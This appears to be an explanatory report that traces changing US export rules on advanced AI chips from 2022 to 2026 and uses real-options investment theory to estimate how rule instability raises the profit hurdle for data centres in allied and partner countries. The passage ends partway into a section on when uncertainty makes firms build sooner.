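# How Changing Rules on Access to AI Chips Affect Investment by US Allies

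## What are compute access rules, and how often have they changed?

Compute access rules are government rules on who may buy, host or remotely use the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), or use the models that run on them. The United States writes the rules that matter most, because American companies design most of these chips. Its first broad controls, in October 2022, restricted sales to China. Since then the United States has widened the controls, drawn up a worldwide system and declined to enforce it, and relaxed some limits on China. In November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on five friendly countries. Companies and governments in friendly countries are deciding whether to invest billions of dollars in data centres that need American chips. Some may wait, buy from other suppliers or try to build their own chips. How reasonable those choices are depends a good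 deal on what the rules have been and how long each has lasted.

An ally has a defence treaty with the United States or a formal designation as an ally under US law. A partner cooperates closely with the United States but has neither. Germany and Japan are allies, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are partners. This distinction has affected the chip rules less than one might expect.

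### Accelerators and the cost of a data centre

The chips in question are accelerators, designed for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. While a general-purpose processor works quickly through a few streams of varied instructions, an accelerator performs many thousands of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work in a large model. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Officials and analysts still use Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, as a unit for comparing amounts of computing power.

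Operators buy accelerators by the server or the rack. In *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) divided the value of servers in Indonesian and Malaysian trade statistics by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, including some ordinary servers. The largest sites are usually measured by electrical power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's equipment accounts for about $35 billion. By those figures, Nvidia's chips and the networking gear it sells with them make up between 58% and 70% of the total. Huang has a commercial interest in these figures, and estimates vary with what they include, but nobody disputes that the chips are the largest expense.

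The other $15 billion to $25 billion goes into land, buildings, substations, backup power and cooling. This money is harder to recover, because an owner can resell accelerators at a discount, if the law allows it, but cannot move a substation out of Malaysia. Developers also spend this money first. They commit to a site and a grid connection a year or more before the chips arrive, so a rule change during construction can leave them with a finished building and no chips to put in it.

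### Why US law reaches chips made abroad

Most accelerators are made outside the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the chips into servers. A Malaysian company buying such a server from a Taiwanese seller may still need permission from the US government, even if no American party is involved in the deal.

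The permission comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations apply to American goods and technology anywhere in the world, even when one foreign company resells them to another. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to goods made abroad if the maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant that depends on American equipment. Nvidia and its competitors design their chips with American software, and TSMC makes them with American machines that it cannot easily replace, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced accelerator made outside China.

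Four more terms concern permission and how much warning a buyer gets. An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular sale or transfer, which the exporter must apply for. A licence exception lets any exporter who meets published conditions ship without applying for a licence. An interim final rule is a regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. An "is-informed" letter is a private notice from BIS to one company that it now needs a licence for certain products, destinations or customers.

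BIS issued the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023, January 2025 and November 2026 as interim final rules, which agencies often reserve for emergencies. For the latest one, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to act without prior notice or comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Foreign investors therefore have no right to see or comment on a draft before the rule takes effect. Letters to individual companies give even less warning. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before any public rule, Nvidia received a letter that required a licence, with immediate effect, for sales of its two best accelerators to China. A year later, Nvidia disclosed in its report to shareholders that it had received another letter, which covered some countries in the Middle East.

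### The China controls and their extension, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, BIS released its first broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The chip provisions took effect two weeks later and covered accelerators that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for the Chinese market with the same processing speed but slower connections.

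A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection limit and began to rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. BIS also began to require licences for exports to more than 40 additional countries from which it feared chips might be diverted to China, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam. Exports to any company headquartered in China needed a licence too, even if the chips were going to a third country. For the first time, the rules covered countries friendly to the United States, and some of the Gulf states on the list, such as Qatar and Kuwait, were formally designated US allies.

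The rule gave a month's notice, from 17 October to 17 November 2023, although the government told Nvidia on 23 October to apply the new requirement to several of its products immediately. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin from that month, repeated press reports that BIS would update the controls at least annually. The forecast held for a while. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. South Korean companies make most of it. From the first three rules, an investor could have guessed the general direction of the fourth.

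### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for exports of advanced accelerators to every country and sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how easily a buyer could get a licence or buy without one.

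The top tier held 18 countries besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could import unlimited numbers of chips for use there under a licence exception. The bottom tier held China, the other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau. BIS would review licence applications for these destinations with a presumption of denial.

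All other countries, about 120, were in the middle tier. BIS capped each of them at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so that many would fill a 70-megawatt data centre, a small fraction of the size of the gigawatt sites that developers were then planning. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year did not count towards the cap, and a company that satisfied BIS that it was secure could obtain a separate, larger allocation. The big American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

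The tiers did not closely match US alliances. Of the 18 countries in the top tier, 16 were allies and two, Ireland and Taiwan, were partners. But 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier, along with Israel, the Philippines and Thailand, which are also US allies.

The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These controls applied to the most capable models whose owners keep the weights private.

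Exporters had to comply with most of the rule's changes by 15 May 2025 and with the rest by 15 January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Industry and US partners and allies had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement but left most of its content open.

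The announcement was good news for the middle tier, but it did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Because parts of the rule repeated or codified older requirements, it was unclear which of those still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS answered one such question on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply the operations outside China of companies headquartered there. That requirement dated from November 2023, and the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not affect it. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing the accelerators they had, "until further notice". This is grandfathering, an exemption for existing facilities, but it is weak because BIS may end it on any day, so an operator with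 a ten-year loan cannot plan on it.

BIS reversed itself on another rule in the same period. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. About six weeks later, after a trade truce with Beijing, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The rule was not specific to chips, but chip exporters had to screen their buyers against it and then decide whether to keep doing so once it was suspended.

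### January to June 2026: China sales, a withdrawn draft and an order about models

The United States mostly tightened its rules on chip exports to China until the end of 2025, then loosened them in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that took effect on publication on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for certain accelerators with case-by-case review. The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. President Trump had announced the change on social media on 8 December, so companies had about five weeks' warning.

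The January rule came with a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go on to a Chinese buyer, so chips bound for China enter the country from Taiwan and incur the tariff. Chips for American data centres are exempt, and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to an allied country do not incur it, so the direct effect on allies was small. But allies could conclude from the episode that even the limits on China, which had been the fixed part of the system since 2022, were open to negotiation.

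The Commerce Department drafted another worldwide rule but withdrew it in March 2026, before publication. According to press reports early that month, the draft would have required licences to export AI chips to almost any country, with stricter conditions for larger clusters. For the largest clusters, officials were considering requiring security commitments from the buyer's government or investment in the United States. Buyers in Japan and Germany, whom the Diffusion Rule had barely affected, now knew that officials had considered requiring licences for them too.

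On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, a step that also affected people who owned no data centre. The department acted three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and the withdrawn models stayed offline until 1 July. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this action and two other events that summer amount to a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

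Foreign customers had little reason to expect to lose access to a hosted model because of export law. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, so long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. During the 19-day interruption, a bank or ministry that had built a service on one of the two models would have had to switch to another model or wait.

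### The interim final rule of November 2026

The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is also the one that most directly affects data centres in friendly countries. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The public may comment until 19 January 2027.

Its first part now requires a licence to ship advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between parties within those countries. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up in China. Two of the five countries are US allies. Thailand is a party to the Manila Pact of 1954 and has been a designated major non-NATO ally since 2003, and Brazil has had the same designation since 2019. The other three are partners. The Commerce Secretary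 can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

Companies with headquarters in the United States, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, do not need the licence. The exporter has to file reports instead, monthly ones according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Companies operating in the same country therefore face different rules. An American cloud company can keep adding chips to its data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, while a Malaysian company nearby has to apply for a licence to get the same chips and may be refused. If the Malaysian company gives up and wants to sell its accelerators to a local rival, that sale needs a licence too, which lowers what it can expect to recover. Within weeks, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of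 AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues.

The second part applies everywhere, including in allied countries. Suppliers need a licence for accelerators if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of online shops and social media.

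"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, which together draw about one megawatt, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. A customer who trains a small model or runs an ordinary business application would stay below the threshold, but even a moderately ambitious Chinese AI developer would cross it. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it also applies across linked data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. The rule sets no minimum share of American content, so it still covers an American chip after someone has built it into a foreign machine. It also applies when an operator changes its customers after the chips have arrived.

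That last provision departs from BIS's earlier reading of the law. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar a data centre from remotely serving customers in places where sending the chips themselves required a licence. Operators in South-East Asia could sign Chinese tenants on that understanding. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind. If those assertions were upheld, operators would face legal doubt about past as well as future business.

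Operators of services that were running before publication have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". The wording does not specify what these restrictions would be or how long they would last. An operator that misses the deadline may keep its existing machines, but its data centre would have a limited commercial life if it could not buy replacements or the next generation of accelerators. Chips in transit have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

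BIS also used the rule to formally repeal most of the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept one exception, for manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. It restored the 2023 licence requirements for the country groups that cover Vietnam and much of the Gulf.

Companies had almost no official warning of the rule, but quite a lot of unofficial warning about the half that covers Chinese use of servers abroad. The House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access as early as September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* carried a report that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI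 Remote Access Rule* followed shortly before the rule was published. Companies had less warning of the licence requirement for the five countries. Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 that officials were drafting limits on Malaysia and Thailand, but no rule followed for more than a year. Morrison Foerster judges that companies had generally anticipated some of the revisions but not others.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule's text, and that it was acting on their instructions. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This makes the next revision harder to predict, because a company that had spent four years learning how BIS makes decisions would now have to study two more institutions with different priorities.

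### The trend and the reversals

| Date | Measure | Notice | Who was affected | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Two weeks for the chip provisions | China | Tightened in 2023, partly relaxed in 2026 |
| October 2023 | Lower thresholds, more countries, Chinese-owned firms abroad | One month; less for some Nvidia products | China; over 40 other countries, including Gulf allies and partners | Core requirements still in force |
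| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Four months to the first compliance date | All countries, in three tiers | Never enforced |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce it | Two days before that date | All countries, mainly the middle tier | Formal repeal of most of the rule in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some China sales, with a 25% tariff | Five weeks from the President's announcement | Chinese buyers, Nvidia and its competitors | Itself a reversal of earlier policy |
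| March 2026 | Draft worldwide licensing rule | Press reports only | Potentially all countries | Withdrawn the same month |
| 12 June 2026 | Order against two Anthropic models | No comment period | Users of the models | Models back on 1 July |
| November 2026 | Licences for five countries; remote-access control | Three days from filing | Two allies, three partners; data centres anywhere with large Chinese customers | In force, with comments open |

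The rules have changed in two ways over these four years, and each calls for a different response from investors. One is a slow tightening around China. BIS controlled chips first, then the workarounds, then Chinese companies abroad, then memory, then rented computing power. Morrison Foerster describes the changes since October 2022 as an expansion "in fits and starts" with a clear long-term trend. A developer could prepare for that trend by declining Chinese tenants or charging them enough to cover the risk of losing them, and a lender could make either a condition of its loan. The remote-access control is severe for anyone who bet against the trend, but it was largely foreseeable.

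The treatment of friendly countries has not been as consistent. A Malaysian or Thai buyer needed no licence in 2024, faced a national ceiling from January 2025, was freed from it in May, and needed a licence from November 2026 unless it belonged to an American group. A Polish buyer went from free access to a ceiling and back in four months. Nobody could have predicted this sequence from Washington's security interests, because much of it resulted from a change of administration, trade talks and, in June 2026, a decision about a single company. Reversals that helped buyers could also cause losses. Buyers that had paid lawyers and security consultants to qualify under the Diffusion Rule lost that money when the rule was dropped, which left them worse off than competitors that had done nothing.

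The revision rate, γ, is the probability that a rule changes in a given year, and past changes give a rough estimate of it. From 7 October 2022 to 5 December 2026 (4.16 years), the rules on accelerators changed three times for a Malaysian buyer, in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026. That is 0.72 changes a year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.72), or 51%. Two of the three changes were adverse, meaning that they lowered the profit of a planned or existing data centre. Counting only adverse changes, the probability is 38% for Malaysia, 21% for Poland, which had one such change, and zero for Germany. The estimate for Germany excludes the June order, which applied to models, not chips.

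These counts are too small to give a precise yearly probability. Three events in four years are statistically compatible with a true probability anywhere from 14% to 88%, and the count includes the Diffusion Rule, which nobody ever had to follow. A developer in Johor deciding in December 2026 whether to put up a building has no better record to go on, and would have to recover the building's cost over ten years or more.

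## Why would an unstable rule delay a data centre that looks profitable?

A developer deciding whether to build in Johor would normally start by calculating the project's net present value (NPV). This is its total expected profits minus the cost of building, with later profits discounted because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. Business students learn to invest whenever the NPV is positive, but that rule compares building now with never building at all, and a developer can often wait a year and decide then. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses a small example to show how much difference the option to wait makes.

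Suppose a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net present value (NPV) of $300. If the owner instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the NPV is $386. Waiting loses a year's sales but avoids the risk of owning a factory worth less than it cost. Building now is better than waiting only if the factory costs less than $642.

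Economists call this approach real-options theory. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Similarly, a developer with a site and a plan can choose to pay for a data centre and receive whatever it turns out to be worth. Building uses up that option, so the value of keeping it is part of the cost of building. In Pindyck's example, the option is worth $386, which brings the full cost of building today to $1,186, more than the factory is worth.

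Bernanke worked out much of the reasoning in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal version 1983) to explain why investment falls so sharply in recessions. Dixit and Pindyck turned the theory into a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (2012), Handley and Limão applied it to companies that must spend money to enter a foreign market while its government may still change the tariff. A company building a data centre under chip rules that Washington may revise is in a similar position.

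### When waiting pays

Waiting has value only if the investment is at least partly irreversible, the investor can postpone it, and the delay brings useful information. If the owner could sell the widget factory for what it cost, building early would carry no risk. If a rival were about to take the only site, the investor would have to build now or lose the chance, and the ordinary NPV rule would apply.

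Waiting is useful only if it brings new information. Bernanke's rule is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news in the next period will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Bernanke points out that uncertainty therefore has no effect on timing if it is unlikely to diminish soon. A developer that expects US policy to be just as unpredictable in 2030 gains nothing by waiting for it to settle, but may still gain by waiting for a particular decision that is likely to stand for a few years.

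Bernanke illustrates this with an energy-importing country just after exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which earn the most if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn the most if it lasts. Either kind earns something, while idle money earns nothing. Yet with a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance that the cartel survives another year, investors build neither if the wrong machine would earn less than 82% of what the right one would. The longer the cartel survives, the surer they become that it will last, and eventually they put all their accumulated savings into energy-saving machines.

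A cloud company choosing between Johor and a site in Japan may build at neither for a while if it cannot tell which will have better access to chips in two years, even though either would make money. Once it knows, it may build quickly. Investment can therefore seem to collapse at first and boom later, with little lost in the long run except time.

### The bad news principle

In the widget example, the advantage of waiting over building now does not depend on how high the price might rise. If the higher price were $250 instead of $150, the NPV of building now would rise from $300 to $800, and the NPV of waiting from $386 to $886. Waiting would still be better by $86, because an owner who waits also builds when the price goes up and collects the higher price from then on. If the higher price stayed at $150 but the lower price were $30 instead of $50, building now would be worth only $200.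 Waiting would still be worth $386, because an owner who waited would not build at either low price, so the advantage of waiting would grow from $86 to $186.

Good news helps investors who have built and those who have waited by the same amount, but bad news hurts mainly those who have built. Economists call this asymmetry the bad news principle. Bernanke concludes that a positive net present value (NPV) is a poor guide to timing. It may be right to start a project with a small positive NPV today and to put off one with an enormous NPV. In his energy example, multiplying the three possible returns by 1,000, 100 and 10 would widen the gaps between them so much that investment would probably stop altogether.

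This principle applies to chip rules. When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's ceilings in May 2025, a Polish developer that had waited could take advantage of the change just as well as one that had already started building. But a company that had started building in Johor before November 2026 was in a much worse position than one that had only looked at land there.

### The hurdle for a $10 billion data centre

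How much more profit should a developer demand before building under an unstable rule? Handley and Limão (2022), in *Trade Policy Uncertainty*, give a formula for exporters facing a tariff that may rise. They note that it also works for regulations whose cost is proportional to export value. A chip rule fits the same form if one can say what share of a data centre's profit it would destroy. The hurdle, the yearly profit at which building now becomes worthwhile, is then:

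required profit = (1 − β)K / (1 − β̃ηℓ), where β̃ = γβ / (1 − β(1 − γ))

K is the cost of the project. β is the value today of a dollar of profit due next year, allowing for interest and obsolescence. γ is the revision rate, η is the chance that a revision is adverse, and ℓ is the share of profit that an adverse revision removes. β̃ is the share of the project's discounted profits that comes after the next revision, and so the share that a revision can affect.

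Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and β = 0.85, which is roughly the result of 8% interest and an 8% yearly loss to obsolescence. Suppose also that 30% of revisions are adverse (η = 0.3) and that an adverse one destroys 60% of the profit (ℓ = 0.6). These values are only illustrative. If the rule never changes, the data centre has to earn $1.50 billion a year. If the rule has a 10% chance of changing each year (γ = 0.1), about 36% of the discounted profits come after the next revision, and the data centre has to earn about $1.60 billion a year. If the chance is 50%, close to the 51% calculated for a Malaysian buyer from the record since 2022, the share rises to 74% and the required profit to about $1.73 billion a year.

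Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. A developer that delays the project by a year loses $1.73 billion in profit but saves $1.50 billion in interest and obsolescence, so the net cost is $230 million. There is also a 15% chance of an adverse revision during that year. If that happened, having built would leave the developer $1.81 billion worse off than waiting. The expected loss from building now, discounted by a year, is also $230 million.

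The same arithmetic explains why a fivefold increase in the revision rate only about doubles the premium, from $105 million to $230 million a year. At γ = 0.1, the chance of an adverse revision is only 3% each year, but the bad rule then lasts ten years on average and costs the owner $4.10 billion. At γ = 0.5, adverse revisions are five times as frequent, but the next revision comes after two years on average and may undo the damage. A government that often reverses itself therefore harms projects more often, but does less harm to each one than a government that tightens its rule and keeps it.

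That result assumes that each revision is independent of the last, but the rules around China have tightened steadily. If adverse changes were permanent, the hurdle at γ = 0.5 would be about $2.07 billion. The share of revisions that are adverse matters about as much. Two of the three changes for a Malaysian buyer were adverse, and setting η to two-thirds in the original formula raises the hurdle to $2.13 billion. Three events are far too few to establish that share, however.

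Companies in the same town can face different hurdles. An American cloud company in Johor is exempt from the licence introduced in November 2026, so its ℓ is close to zero while the exemption lasts, and its hurdle stays near $1.50 billion. The American company would then do well to build a project expected to bring in $1.60 billion a year, while its Malaysian neighbour would do better to postpone the same project. Malaysia might end up with almost as many data centres as under a stable rule, but with fewer Malaysian owners.

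Even $1.73 billion is only 15% above the hurdle under a fixed rule, a modest gap by the standards of this literature. Pindyck works through a model by McDonald and Siegel in which a project's value changes at random, with a standard deviation of 20% a year. If the interest rate and the project's yearly payout are both 4%, the project must be worth twice its cost before the company should invest. Raising the payout to 8% lowers that to 1.39 times, because the company gives up more income for each year it waits. AI data centres have to earn their money back quickly, before their chips are out of date, so waiting is expensive for their owners.

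### Uncertainty or an expected tightening?

So far the example has included adverse and neutral revisions, but no favourable ones. In that case, uncertainty itself has no effect on the hurdle. The possibility of an adverse revision lowers the expected profit, and an ordinary NPV calculation using that lower figure would give the same $1.73 billion. A developer whose project fell below that level would cancel it rather than delay it, since there would be no improvement to wait for.

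The rule might also be revised favourably, with the same probability and effect size as the adverse revision. When the rule changes, profit then has a 30% chance of falling by 60%, a 30% chance of rising by 60%, and a 40% chance of staying the same. Average profit and ordinary NPV are the same as under a fixed rule, so by the NPV standard the project breaks even at $1.50 billion. But the hurdle for building now is still $1.73 billion, because of the bad news principle.

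| Yearly chance of a revision (γ) | Hurdle for building now | Break-even by ordinary NPV, adverse revisions only | Break-even by ordinary NPV, favourable revisions equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50bn | $1.50bn | $1.50bn |
| 0.1 | $1.60bn | $1.60bn | $1.50bn |
| 0.5 | $1.73bn | $1.73bn | $1.50bn |

Under this second set of assumptions, with γ = 0.5, a project that earns $1.60 billion a year has an NPV of $0.67 billion if built now. Waiting for a favourable revision is worth $1.07 billion, even if the opportunity loses value as fast as the equipment would. So the developer should wait, even though building now would be profitable. The wait would average almost seven years, because a favourable revision has only a 15% chance of arriving each year.

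The remedy depends on why developers are holding back. If they expect tighter rules on average, a more predictable timetable would not help much, because it would only tell them when the rules would tighten. If they are waiting because the rules might go either way, a government could bring investment forward by committing to the present rule, without relaxing it.

Investment figures alone cannot show whether companies are holding back because of uncertainty or because they expect worse conditions, since both lead to fewer new data centres. Campello and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Corporate Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, warn that researchers easily mistake a change in the expected outcome for a change in the uncertainty around it. They suggest also looking at what companies sell. Selling or closing a site is costly to reverse too, so uncertainty should make owners delay it, while an expectation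 of worse conditions should make them sell sooner. This test would be hard to apply in Malaysia after November 2026, because an owner might be unable to sell for lack of a licence.

The effect of an unstable rule also depends on how favourable current conditions are. In the Handley–Limão model, a higher revision rate adds uncertainty without changing expected profits only if current conditions are at their long-run average. Malaysian companies in early 2026 had almost unrestricted access to American chips, so a change was more likely to hurt them than to help, and a higher revision rate would also have lowered their expected profits. After November they faced a licence requirement, and the next change might well be an improvement. A Malaysian company that shelves a project in December 2026 may be doing so mainly because the current rule lowers profits, and only partly because the rule may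 change.

Expectations may often matter more than uncertainty. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) found that they did for Chinese exports to the United States before 2001, when Congress reviewed China's tariff treatment every year. But that finding concerns shipments of goods, which an importer can adjust far more easily than a developer can adjust a building.

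### How much of a data centre is irreversible?

Pindyck gives several reasons why an owner may be unable to recover an investment. Some assets are useful only in one industry. A steel plant, for example, can be sold only to other steelmakers, so it loses most of its value when the steel industry does badly. Other assets, including computers, resell for well below their purchase price even when new, partly because buyers suspect that the seller is getting rid of a bad one. Governments can also make an investment irreversible by restricting its sale. A data centre in Johor has all three problems, though they affect different parts of it.

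By Jensen Huang's figures, land, buildings, power and cooling would account for $3.0 billion to $4.2 billion of a $10 billion project, and Nvidia's equipment for the rest. The building is like the steel plant, because its heavy power supply and cooling are worth a lot to another data centre operator but little to a warehouse company. The land, and perhaps the grid connection, would still have some value to a factory.

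A resale market does not remove the reason to delay. Bernanke argues that second-hand prices will reflect the same bad news that made the owner want to sell, so resale helps only if people disagree about what counts as bad news. For data centres, they do to some extent. Losing access to American chips is bad news for every Malaysian operator, but an American company that needs no licence could still use the building. It could offer less, though, knowing that the seller had few other bidders. Accelerators are easier to resell, because a licence requirement in Malaysia does not make them less useful in Germany. But the owner would have to remove them, ship them and accept a discount for their age. Selling them to a Malaysian rival instead would require a licence.

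Resale would probably lower the hurdle less than one might think if the rules change often, because a good resale market is worth most to owners when a bad rule is likely to last. In the $10 billion example at γ = 0.5, an adverse revision leaves the owner $1.81 billion worse off than if it had waited. The owner would therefore sell only for more than about $8.2 billion, or 82% of what it paid, and otherwise keep the site and hope for a better rule. At γ = 0.1, the loss is $4.10 billion and the owner would sell for anything above $5.9 billion.

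Campello and Kankanhalli show that companies have more reason to wait when a decision would cost more to reverse. For a data centre, that cost changes during construction. A developer that has only an option on the land can withdraw cheaply. Once it has put up the building and paid for the substation, it may have spent $3 billion to $4 billion and still have no chips. A new licence requirement at that point could take away nearly all the profit, so ℓ would be close to 1 until the developer got a licence or found a buyer. After the chips arrive, the risk falls for a time. Under the November 2026 rule, an operator without large Chinese customers could keep running its machines, and its losses would begin when it needed new ones. Grandfathering, if investors trusted it, would lower ℓ further for existing sites.

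Staged spending also lets developers compromise between building and waiting by securing the land and power first and ordering the chips once they know the rule. This limits what they can lose, but the formula leaves it out because it treats the $10 billion as a single payment. The formula also assumes that profit starts immediately, whereas a developer whose site takes two years to build can't count on opening under the rule it started with. The chance that the rule stays unchanged for those two years is 25% at γ = 0.5, compared with 81% at γ = 0.1. Waiting for a good rule before starting is worth less when the rule may change before the site opens.

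Whether a developer can wait depends on the site, since a land option or an offer of a grid connection may expire, and a customer may sign with someone else. If the developer can wait, a short delay may be easier to justify than a long one. By mid-February 2027 the comment period on the November rule will have closed, and BIS will probably have decided some of the first licence applications. For a project that just meets the $1.73 billion hurdle, waiting from early December until then would cost under $50 million. Since an adverse revision would cost the owner $1.81 billion, the delay would be worthwhile if there were even a 3% chance of learning of one during those weeks. Waiting several years for Washington to settle on a policy is much harder to defend, because nothing since 2022 suggests that it will.

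In Handley and Limão's model, companies that have already paid their entry costs keep operating after conditions worsen, even if they would not enter again. Existing data centres would therefore stay open after an adverse rule, and the number in operation might keep rising for a year or two as half-built sites opened. The delay would appear first in land purchases, grid applications and loan agreements that never happened, which are much harder to count than operating data centres.

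Investors can have reason to wait even if they don't dislike risk. Bernanke's result also holds for people who enjoy risk, and Pindyck shows that the owner of the widget factory would still do better to wait if they could insure against the price change. Lenders are a separate obstacle because they get back at most their loan plus interest, however well the data centre does, but may lose much of the loan if it does badly. They will therefore worry about an unfavourable rule change even when the developer has no option to wait.

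Suppose a lender offers a ten-year loan at 8%, which costs about $149 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed. A data centre earning $1.73 billion a year could in principle repay more than its whole $10 billion cost. After an adverse revision it would earn only $0.69 billion a year, enough to repay about $4.6 billion. A lender that wanted to be sure of repayment under the worse rule would lend at most $4.6 billion, and in practice less, since lenders usually want a margin of safety. The developer would have to raise at least $5.4 billion from shareholders, who generally expect a higher return than lenders. If this raised the project's overall cost of capital from about 8% to about 11%, β would fall from 0.85 to 0.83 and the hurdle would rise from $1.73 billion to $1.95 billion. This increase of $220 million a year is almost as much as the unstable rule had already added.

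## When does the same uncertainty make firms build sooner?

In the examples so far, a developer that waits gives up some profit but can still build later. But if a new US export rule might bar chip purchases next year, a developer that waits to find out could end up unable to build at all.

A two-date example shows when this is reason enough to build now. Suppose a data centre will be worth $12 billion once built. It costs $10 billion to build today or $9 billion next year, because the same computing power gets cheaper, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If access to chips is certain, building now earns $2 billion and waiting earns 0.9 × (12 − 9) = $2.7 billion, so the developer should wait.

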